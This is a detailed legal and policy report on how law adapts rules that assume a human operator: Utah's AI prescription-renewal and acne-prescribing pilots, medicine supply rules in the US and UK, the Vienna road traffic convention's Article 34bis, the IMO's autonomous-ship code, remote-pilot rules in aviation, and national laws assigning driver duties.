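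The last requirement concerns payment. Claims under Medicare's drug benefit need the prescriber's individual National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that the government issues only to human beings. A state could therefore license an AI system to prescribe, and its older patients might still have to pay for the drugs themselves. (Some states also require a doctor to sign off when an insurer's software recommends refusing treatment.)

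### Prescribing without a doctor

For decades, states have been relaxing the rule that medical orders must come from a doctor. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, can prescribe in every state. Georgia was the last to allow it, in 2006. All six functions are still served after this change, because the nurse passes exams, assesses the patient, makes the decision, and can lose the licence or face a malpractice claim if the decision was bad.

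Pharmacists have narrower powers. Many can start or adjust treatment under a protocol agreed with a doctor. Most states also let them supply an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). In Utah, the pharmacist may supply a non-controlled drug the patient already takes, either for 30 days or in the quantity last supplied. The pharmacist can base this decision on little more than the pharmacy's record of past supplies.

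Standing orders go further, because a doctor authorises treatment for people the doctor will never meet. In 2015, Pennsylvania's physician general signed one that let pharmacists supply naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to anybody in the state. Hospitals also use standing orders, and Medicare's rules require their medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve each one, check it against recognised guidelines and review it regularly. A practitioner must still authenticate the order in the patient's record.

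| Arrangement | Who decides about this patient | What it kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse prescribing | The nurse practitioner | All six functions, now supplied by the nurse | The doctor's longer training |
| Pharmacist's protocol or emergency refill | The pharmacist | A licensed person who attends to the patient and answers for mistakes | The prescriber's attention to this supply |
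| Standing order | The nurse or pharmacist who applies it | The doctor's authorising act, and the skill and attention of whoever applies it | The doctor's judgement about the individual |

A standing order is the closest of these to software because its criteria are fixed in advance. But a licensed human applies them and may notice that the patient is confused or short of breath. An AI system can renew a prescription with no licensed human involved until the pharmacist fills it.

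### Redefining "practitioner"

One proposed repair is to change the definition. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), after a similar bill in 2023. It would count an AI system as a "practitioner licensed by law" under section 503(b) if a state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised it as a medical device. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and appears to have gone no further. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

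The FDA condition would require the agent's competence to be certified, although the bill also accepts an emergency authorisation, which the FDA can grant on weaker evidence than a normal approval. The bill doesn't specify who would be responsible for a bad prescription or who would pay for the harm. A state statute could fill those gaps, but the bill doesn't require it to. The bill also doesn't amend the controlled-drug rule or Medicare's payment rules, so the clinic's renewal would still be unlawful.

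Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### Utah's waiver

Utah agreed not to enforce its definition of a practitioner against particular companies, rather than change it. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by the legislature in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The agency that enforces the rule must agree. The power is now in section 13-72-401 of the Utah Code.

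The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version the parties signed in October 2025, despite its title. It lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The AI may not handle controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change a dose.

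Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It sends complicated cases to a doctor. Otherwise, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI.

The waiver has three main parts:

- The state's licensing division won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company keeps to the agreement.
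- The division treats the AI as meeting certain telehealth duties, such as documenting the patient's history, if it follows the company's workflow. This is a deeming clause, a provision that treats a requirement as met although, taken literally, it is not.
- The division won't discipline a clinician whose only involvement is "being the named prescriber" and who doesn't deal with the patient.

The pilots name a human prescriber because Utah can't waive federal law. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence and NPI. This probably satisfies the wording of the federal prescription and payment rules, but it is doubtful that it satisfies their purpose once the pilot reaches the stage where the physician may never look at the case.

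The same page tells patients that the licensing standards for these physicians "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the third part of Doctronic's waiver. The division has promised not to discipline a physician for a harmful renewal that merely carries the physician's name. Under the agreement, the state has therefore given up much of its ability to sanction the operator, although it can still end the pilot.

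Another federal question is whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Nobody has therefore had to settle the question, and a different administration could take another view.

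### Who is liable in Utah

The waiver binds only the licensing division, so an injured patient can still sue Doctronic. Companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or set aside their own money. Doctronic has also agreed to cover any claims against the state agencies.

The company's terms of service at first disclaimed liability. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that they said Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the first two terms for AI renewals and no longer applying the limit. Without those changes, a patient harmed by a heart drug could have faced an argument that they had agreed to give up almost all compensation.

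Utah applied the lesson in its later agreement with Nolla Health, which treats acne. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms may not exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This ensures that someone is liable to pay if the patient wins, but it doesn't set a test for whether the AI was negligent. A patient may still have to prove what a competent doctor would have done with the same information.

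### What Doctronic's trial has found

The agreement set out three phases. Physicians would check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy, and each renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it had gone. They would then review 5–10% of renewals every month.

The first threshold, 250 patients, was too low for such a long list of drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) counts 192 drugs, which would have meant an average of 1.3 patients per drug if each patient renewed one. Requests for common blood-pressure pills could have met the threshold before the system had handled any requests for some riskier drugs. Utah has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. It also removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

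In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations, and physicians would disagree with about 65. If the rates stayed the same in the third phase, a 5–10% sample would include only three to seven of those 65, and the review would come after the renewals had gone out.

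The AI wasn't necessarily wrong in those disagreements. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the AI was generally too cautious. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to fool the system.

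These results are encouraging but limited. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent evaluation. The 91% is also lower than the more than 99% that a state spokesperson cited at the launch, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The company's application gives a similar figure, 99.2%, but it comes from a different task, comparing treatment plans in 500 urgent-care visits. In those visits, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time.

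The state also had no robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision for the pilot to continue.

### Nolla's stages on 1,000 prescriptions

Since October 2026, Nolla's AI has been allowed to start a treatment, a larger step than renewing one. Patients pay $4.99, give some medical history and upload photographs of their face. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose condition is severe.

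A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. After that, physicians check a sample, which the state says must be at least 10%. Suppose 1,000 patients each get one prescription and the company moves to each new stage as early as it can:

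| Prescriptions | Approved before issue | Reviewed afterwards | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101–500 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 501–1,000 | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Total | 100 | 450 | 450 |

Physicians approved only 10% of the prescriptions before issue and never looked at 45%. Because the quota for prior approval is fixed, the share approved in advance shrinks as the service grows, and would fall to 1% by the 10,000th prescription.

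Accounts of the thresholds differ. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 more patients (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). That would leave 360 prescriptions unreviewed instead of 450. The state's published answers are stricter about the first stage. They require two independent physicians to approve each prescription. Before the company can advance, the AI must also, across "hundreds of cases", miss no mandatory refusals and agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, a threshold that Doctronic's 91% would not meet.

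Even if physicians found no serious mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). Nolla's adviser also points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand, which are evidence about that rate to the extent that they resemble real patients.

Reviewing most cases afterwards seems reasonable for acne creams, because the most common harm is irritated skin and the patient can stop using the cream. It would be much worse for flecainide, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm before anyone reviews the case. Which drugs the agent may prescribe probably matters more for patient safety than the share of prescriptions a physician approves.

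### The argument over the pilots

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that refills require a physician's authorization because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

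The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it hardly addressed the later phases, which worried the board. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the state.

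National bodies have been critical too. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that "without physician input" AI poses serious risks to patients and doctors. In a Managed Healthcare Executive article (2026), Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice". But Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, said in the same article that he didn't think it was "necessarily a risky or even impressive task".

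Doctronic mainly replies that the careful refill the board describes often doesn't happen. It writes in its proposal that clinicians "often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient", or work through a standard set of questions. If so, a system that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement. The company also argues that delays make people stop taking their medicine. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that this contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year, although nobody yet knows how many the pilot might prevent.

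The strength of that reply depends on what the AI can see. The memorandum concedes that a Surescripts record lacks the test results and blood-pressure readings that matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist could at least take a reading before renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The state chose to encourage but not require access to medical records, because a requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor.

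A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones as they are actually done, mistakes included, using reviewers who don't know which is which. Until someone does that, both sides are comparing the pilot with a version of medical practice that suits them. For some patients, a simpler remedy is for doctors to authorise a year's refills at once. This can save physicians two hours a day, according to an American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's own proposal. It doesn't help someone with no doctor, but it makes many renewals unnecessary and leaves the decision with the doctor.

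### Britain's written directions

British law has also let more people supply prescription drugs, while still requiring a professional to make the decision. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a prescription-only medicine generally needs a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner". The term covers doctors and dentists, as well as nurses, pharmacists and some others with a prescribing qualification.

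The closest British equivalent to Doctronic's protocol is a patient group direction. This is a written instruction for supplying a particular medicine without an individual prescription. It specifies which patients may have the medicine, which may not, and when to refer a patient elsewhere. A clinic might use one for emergency contraception or a travel vaccine. A doctor and a pharmacist sign the direction, and an organisation such as an NHS body authorises it.

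A programmer could quickly turn most such directions into software, but the regulations allow only listed kinds of registered health professional to supply medicines under them, and the organisation must authorise each professional by name. An AI system therefore couldn't lawfully supply the medicine, even if it applied every criterion perfectly. A physician's name on the paperwork wouldn't make the software a registered professional, so Britain would have to amend the regulations to run Utah's later phases.

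Patients in England can get some of the same convenience through repeat dispensing. A prescriber authorises up to a year's supply in instalments, and the pharmacist asks before each one whether anything has changed. This works only for people with a stable condition and a prescriber. It would do little for Utah adults who have no primary care provider, about a fifth of the state's adults by one estimate in its memorandum.

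## How road, shipping and aviation treaties were changed

Utah could suspend its licensing rule for one company by signing an agreement with that company. A government has less freedom when a treaty assumes a human operator, because the other parties have to accept a change, or at least not object to it. Road traffic, shipping and aviation treaties all make this assumption. Their members have dealt with the absence of a human operator by treating one as present, by allowing the human to be somewhere else, and by requiring permission to operate without one.

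### What the Vienna Convention requires of a driver

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, usually called the Vienna Convention, lets people drive across borders under roughly the same rules. The United Nations' official membership record, *Convention on Road Traffic*, lists 91 parties. They include most of Europe, but not the United States, Japan or China.

Article 8 begins, "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." The driver must be fit to drive, know how to drive, and be able to control the vehicle at all times. Article 13 adds that drivers must keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any required manoeuvre. A driver is "any person who drives", a definition that does not require the person to be inside the vehicle.

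Automation weakens these provisions in stages. A car that steers itself while someone supervises has a driver, but it's debatable whether that person is in control, and an empty car has no driver. Governments amended the convention twice, once to address each problem.

### The 2016 amendment: systems that help a driver

By the early 2010s, carmakers were selling cars that could brake and steer by themselves for short periods. A strict reader of Article 13 could argue that their drivers weren't always in control. The parties responded by adding Article 8(5bis), which took effect on 23 March 2016.

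The paragraph is a deeming clause. It treats a system that influences how a vehicle is driven as compatible with the control requirements if the system meets the international technical rules for vehicles or, if it doesn't, if the driver can override it or switch it off. A new kind of lane-keeping system that no UN regulation covers would therefore be acceptable if the driver could override it by turning the wheel.

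The override test is better known, but the clause doesn't require an override if a system passes the first test. In practice, the UN's steering regulation separately requires one for driver assistance. Both tests concern control, and the amendment didn't change the requirement that every vehicle have a driver, so the legality of an empty car was as doubtful in 2017 as it had been in 1968.

### Article 34bis: a driver by legal fiction

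Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland proposed the next repair. Their text became Article 34bis, which has been in force since 14 July 2022. Under it, the driver requirement "is deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using" an ADS that meets certain conditions (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021).

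There are two conditions:

- It complies with the country's technical rules for vehicles, and with any international ones that apply there.
- It complies with the country's legislation on operation, meaning how and where people may use it.

UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) explains the conditions. The first covers the law on vehicle design, both where governments approve vehicles before sale and where manufacturers certify their own. The second lets each country add any requirements it wants. A country with no legislation on operating these vehicles presumably can't use the clause, because the system would have nothing to comply with.

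The word "while" limits the fiction to the time when the automated system is driving. If the system drives on the motorway and hands over to a person at the exit, the car needs a real driver again from that point. The sponsors corrected the French text on a similar point. Its definition of an automated driving system had translated "sustained" control as *ininterrompue* (uninterrupted), which might have excluded any system that ever hands over, so they changed it to *prolongée* (prolonged).

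The last sentence of the article limits its effect to the territory where the domestic rules apply. Suppose Belgium authorises a driverless lorry that then crosses into France. Belgian law satisfies the convention as far as the border, and after that the lorry needs to comply with French law. The sponsors wanted this so that no country would have to accept automated vehicles, or take steps to keep them out, just because a neighbour allowed them. The limit was a sensible concession to reach agreement, but it is odd in a treaty about international traffic, because the article helps vehicles that cross borders least.

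A bigger gap concerns the driver's other duties. Article 31 of the convention requires a driver who has been in an accident to stop, give their identity if asked and, if somebody is hurt, tell the police. If a driverless shuttle knocks down a cyclist, Article 34bis deems the shuttle to have had a driver, but there is no actual driver to call the police, and the article doesn't transfer that duty to the manufacturer, the owner or a passenger. It also doesn't settle whether someone sitting behind the wheel while the system drives is still a driver for other purposes.

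The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* gives the purpose of the design as letting each country make sure that somebody fulfils the driver's duties, in a way that fits its own law. The article allows this but doesn't require it. National legislation on speed limits and insurance would probably count as "legislation governing operation" even if it didn't cover accidents.

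### How silence amended the treaty

Both amendments could take effect without dozens of parliaments voting for them. Under Article 49 of the convention, the UN circulates a proposed amendment and the parties have twelve months to object. If fewer than a third of them reject it or ask for a conference, it counts as accepted, even by parties that never replied, and takes effect six months later.

| Step | 2016 amendment | Article 34bis |
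|---|---|---|
| UN circulates the text | 23 September 2014 | 14 January 2021 |
| Time for objections ends | 23 September 2015 | 14 January 2022 |
| Amendment takes effect | 23 March 2016 | 14 July 2022 |

With today's 91 parties, stopping an amendment would take 31 objections. The United Nations record lists only four governments that wrote to accept Article 34bis: Finland, Switzerland, the UK and the Netherlands. The UK did not need to reply, but did so three days before the deadline.

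A treaty change can take effect without binding a country that objects to it. In 1993, for example, Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a proposed rule that drivers joining a motorway must give way to traffic already on it. Norway preferred the "zip-fastener" principle, in which cars merge alternately. The rule took effect for the other parties, and those three kept their own rules.

This procedure works well for removing an obstacle, because a government that doesn't care about driverless cars has no reason to hold up one that does. But silence is weak evidence that a government has prepared for the change. A government that stayed silent in 2021 may have studied the text closely or never read it.

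### Managing without the clause under the 1949 convention

The older Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, from 1949, also requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The US and Japan are parties to it. It is harder to amend because two-thirds of its parties must agree, and the Department for Transport noted that there had been no pressure among them for a change.

These countries rely on interpretation instead. In 2012 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the 1949 convention probably permits automated driving, because a person who can intervene is "able to control" the vehicle. This argument works well for a car with somebody at the wheel, but is weaker for the driverless taxis that have carried paying passengers in Phoenix since 2020, where a remote employee may advise the software but doesn't drive. To defend driverless taxis, a government would have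 to argue that a company or its software can be the "driver", or that the treaty's aim of road safety matters more than its exact words.

Such arguments haven't needed to be very good, because nobody has had much reason to challenge them. Countries can take a dispute over the convention to the International Court of Justice, but none appears to have sued another over a driverless car. In the US, Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and a private person would have trouble enforcing the convention in court. Japan has allowed driverless services under its own road traffic law since April 2023.

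Article 34bis may have made the interpretation harder to defend. If the parties to the 1968 convention needed a new article to allow driverless cars, the matching words in the 1949 convention presumably still forbid them. The British government, however, considered both conventions flexible enough already and called the amendment "merely clarificatory". It had its own interest in the question because territories such as the Isle of Man were then still under the 1949 convention and an older one from 1926.

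Relying on an untested interpretation of a treaty is quick and takes little effort, and it seems to be enough for driverless taxis that stay in one city. A company planning a driverless lorry route between two countries would want more legal certainty.

### The unfinished traffic instrument

A group of experts at UNECE's road safety forum is drafting a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. The instrument would be the natural place to decide when one country must recognise another's authorisation and who must perform the driver's remaining duties. The group met in December 2024 (United Nations, *Group of Experts on drafting a new legal instrument*, 2024) and was still meeting a year later (United Nations, *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument*, 2025). The forum does not appear to have adopted anything since.

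Technical rules have moved much faster. The ADS regulation adopted in June 2026 requires manufacturers to have audited safety processes, monitor their vehicles in use and fit a data recorder. A country can use it to satisfy the first condition of Article 34bis, but the second still depends on the country's own traffic law. Francois Guichard, secretary of UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, therefore overstates the regulation's effect when he describes it as the first global framework "to legally enable fully autonomous vehicles" in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

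One version of the regulation, for countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, is still in the usual six-month period for objections. The UN received the text on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so the period should end in early 2027.

### Shipping: the master stays, but may work ashore

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each country to ensure that every ship on its register is "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications". Adding a deeming clause like Article 34bis was never realistic, because the convention is so hard to amend. Under its simplified amendment procedure, a single objection within twelve months defeats a proposal. The full procedure requires ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and governments have never formally amended the text.

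The IMO also has no authority to change the convention, so the agency's legal committee left it out of the treaty review described earlier, according to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*. Any new rules for autonomous ships therefore had to leave each ship with a master, but the convention doesn't specify where the master has to be.

In May 2026 the IMO's safety committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and to the centres on land that control them. A ship's country of registration decides whether it needs the code, which is for cases where complying with the ordinary rules would be impracticable or insufficient. The code excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft. It can apply to a ship with a full crew if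 a single key function, such as avoiding collisions, is autonomous.

The provisions on the master are the centre of the code:

- A human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, however much of the work software is doing.
- The master may be at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if any crew or other people are.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.
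- A new master needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.
- The master should be able to intervene, receive the ship's alerts at all times, and approve a voyage plan before the software can use it.

A working group of three IMO committees had already agreed in 2024 that a master can delegate tasks but not the overriding responsibility (IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024)). So the master is still responsible when software steers the ship or a colleague watches the radar. The code allows software to perform or supervise a control action, but software can't be the master.

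This keeps most of the operator's functions in one identifiable person. The master can lose their certificate, and the remote operators must be at least as qualified as the seafarers' convention requires. Sanctions could still be awkward to enforce, because if a ship registered in Panama has its master at a desk in Norway, Panama has to supervise a workplace in another country. One delegation pointed out in 2024 that a control centre, unlike a ship, isn't an extension of the flag state's territory. The group decided that other IMO bodies had already discussed this enough.

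Some mariners object to an absent master altogether. An article in Seaways' *MASS* argues that a ship in trouble on the open sea can't get help as quickly as one near a port, so it needs a competent person on board. The code's rules are largely consistent with this for ships with people on board. When nobody is on board, the people at risk are on other ships or in the water, and a master on land may or may not be able to help them.

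Read literally, the code's rule about people on board would require an uncrewed ship to have a master on board once it picked up a survivor from a sinking yacht. A sensible regulator wouldn't insist on this, but the binding version should address the case, since the IMO's own review identified rescue as one of the gaps.

### From guidance to binding rules

Governments may apply the code from 1 July 2026, but it doesn't bind them. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable for a mandatory version. The committee was to start designing a trial period in December 2026, governments will work on the mandatory text from 2028, and the IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030. It would take effect on 1 January 2032 as part of SOLAS.

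The last two dates are eighteen months apart because of the SOLAS amendment procedure, which also counts silence as acceptance. Governments have at least a year to object, and a change takes effect six months after that period ends, so July 2030 is about the latest adoption date that allows a start in January 2032.

In May 2026 the working group ran out of time to discuss how the trial period should work, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. The report also records the view that the quality of the rules should come before the deadline, which seems right, because the trial is supposed to supply evidence that nobody has yet. One delegation thought it was too early even to decide whether a control room on land can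 count as part of a ship's bridge.

### Can one master answer for several ships?

Much of the commercial appeal of remote control depends on whether one person can be master of several ships at once, since a company that needs a separate master for each ship saves less. The code doesn't settle this. Its rule that a ship may have only one master at a time doesn't prevent one person from being master of two ships.

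Several provisions assume that a centre will run more than one ship. Each ship needs its own minimum staffing document, and a plan must cover the whole centre. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the approval. Screens that show alerts from several ships must sort the alerts by ship and let an operator hand some of them to a colleague. These provisions cover centres and their staff, and none specifies a number of ships per master.

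The gap was deliberate, as the joint working group supported having one master for several ships in principle in 2023 but left the conditions for later. In a draft submission circulated as the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), Germany and others noted that nobody had discussed the conditions since, and suggested doing so during the trial period.

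A rough calculation shows why the conditions matter. Suppose each ship needs its master's full attention 5% of the time, at random, and one master's post covers the ships around the clock. With a single ship, the master never has to choose. With more, two ships will sometimes need the same person at once:

| Ships per master | Share of time when two or more need the master | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
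| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 22 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 64 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 198 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 755 |

The 5% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Going from two ships to ten multiplies the fleet by five and conflicts by about 34. The table also underestimates conflicts because real emergencies are not independent. A storm can hit every ship in the same sea, and a failed satellite link can cut them all off at once. The code partly accounts for this danger by requiring an alarm when abnormal conditions affect more than one ship.

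A master can probably be formally responsible for several ships if the country of registration approves the staffing. But the code requires "the means to intervene when necessary", and in an emergency, dedicated operators including the master should be able to take control until it is over. A master already dealing with one ship's emergency can't meet that requirement for another. A workable condition would be a second qualified master on call who can take formal command within a stated time. The existing handover rules would then apply, and each ship in trouble would have its own master in charge.

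### Aviation: permission first, then a remote pilot

Aviation's founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, provided for pilotless aircraft from the start. Under Article 8, an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" may fly without one over a country only with that country's special authorisation and on its terms. The country must also make sure that the flight doesn't endanger other civil aircraft. The drafters had an existing example, since armed forces were already using radio-controlled planes for target practice.

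The article gives every country a veto and leaves it to decide who is responsible for the flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, later filled in much of the detail by introducing the role of remote pilot, who controls the aircraft from elsewhere and has essentially the same duties as a pilot in the cockpit. ICAO added remotely piloted aircraft to its rules of the air in 2012, and its licensing standards for remote pilots have applied since November 2022. Its early guidance did not cover fully autonomous aircraft.

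ICAO could make this change without amending the treaty, because the technical standards are in annexes. Its council adopts changes to the annexes by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect after about three months unless a majority of member countries disapprove. A country that can't or won't comply can notify ICAO that its rules differ. This makes the annexes easier to change than either road convention, but it also makes the rules less uniform.

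US rules for small drones began with a role similar to the off-board master. Since 2016 they have made a certified remote pilot directly responsible for each flight. That pilot may not fly more than one drone at a time without a waiver, whereas the shipping code left open how many ships one master may control at once.

In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, such as those delivering parcels. It would move responsibility for safe operation from the pilot to the company holding the permit or certificate. The company would appoint a supervisor and people to monitor flights, but none of them would need a pilot's certificate. These drones largely fly themselves, so a person's skill at the controls adds little.

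Under the proposal, competence would come from the company's training and from evidence that the aircraft meets technical standards. The FAA could sanction the company by suspending its permission to fly, which is a heavier penalty than taking away one employee's certificate. But no individual would have a professional licence at stake on a particular flight. A pilot who refuses to take off in bad weather is protecting their own licence as well as the people below. The company would have to create the same caution through its own procedures.

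### Choosing between the techniques

| | Road: deem the driver to exist | Shipping: keep the master, allow remote work | Aviation: require permission and name a remote pilot or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 22 months from adoption to legal force | Review began in 2017; binding rules planned for 2032 | Exception available since 1944; standards for remote pilots came much later |
| Certainty | High on whether a car needs a driver, but only within one country | High on who is responsible; low on how many ships one master may have | High for whoever holds an authorisation; no general right to fly |
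| Responsibility | Left to national law | Stays with one person | With the remote pilot, or with the company under the US proposal |

Article 34bis was adopted quickly mainly because it left open who is responsible. About eighty governments could accept it by not objecting, since none of them had to choose between carmakers, owners and passengers. The shipping code, by contrast, keeps the existing rule that the master is responsible. This gives an injured party someone to hold responsible, but it is fair to the master only if the master can see what is happening and has time to act.

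A deeming clause would treat the clinic's refill as though a practitioner had issued it. The patient would get her sleeping tablets lawfully, but no particular person would have to check whether they still suited her. The shipping approach would make a doctor somewhere responsible for every renewal, which is close to how Utah's pilot programs use the physician's name. The FAA's approach would hold the company responsible and let the regulator shut down the service. The FAA's approach fits best when human skill no longer makes much difference, which nobody has yet shown for sleeping tablets.

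A legislator can also combine them. Article 34bis would have been a much better model if it had included a third condition, requiring domestic law to name who must perform each of the driver's remaining duties. Each country could still have made its own choice, but it would have had to do so before allowing automated cars on its roads. The extra condition might have reduced support for the amendment in 2021, but blocking it required objections from one-third of the parties, so it could probably have survived the loss of a few votes.

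## National road laws: who takes over the driver's duties

Article 34bis leaves the driver's remaining duties to national law. Legislators have given them to various parties, including the software, its owner, a human supervisor outside the car and the manufacturer.

### What a driver owes besides driving

Traffic laws give drivers at least six duties that somebody or something else has to take over when nobody is driving:

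- Obeying signals: an ADS can stop at a red light, but it also has to understand an officer waving traffic around a crash.
- Holding a licence: official approval of the vehicle can replace the driving test, although staff who help the car from a control room may need licences too.
- Belting children: software can refuse to set off, but a person has to fasten the belt.
- Stopping after a crash: the car can stop, and an employee elsewhere can phone the police and give the owner's name. Neither can help an injured cyclist out of the road.
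- Talking to the police: an employee can do this over a voice link, if one answers.
- Paying fines: a company can pay, but it has no driving licence to lose.

The voice link matters in emergencies. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire engines.

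### US states: declare somebody the operator

Florida took the simplest approach. Under section 316.85 of its statutes, "the automated driving system, when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator" of the vehicle. This lets rules about operators apply to the system without the legislature having to amend each one. It works well enough for red lights but badly for seat belts, because Florida makes the operator responsible for seeing that children wear them. A court could find that the system doesn't have this duty, since the clause applies "unless the context otherwise requires", but then nobody would have it.

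Florida dealt with crashes separately. The usual duties to stay and give information don't apply to a fully autonomous car if its owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the car can alert the police itself.

Texas's 2017 law treated the owner of the automated driving system (ADS), a party that can pay, as the operator for judging compliance with traffic laws. It treated the ADS itself as licensed. Georgia's definition of an operator includes any person who "causes" a fully autonomous vehicle to travel with its system engaged, which might include a passenger who taps a button to start the trip. In the clinic's case, an AI agent sent the car, so a Georgia court would first have to decide whether the agent's request counted as the clinic's.

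### Germany: a supervisor outside the car

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who doesn't have to be in the car. The supervisor is a natural person who can switch off the autonomous function and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes.

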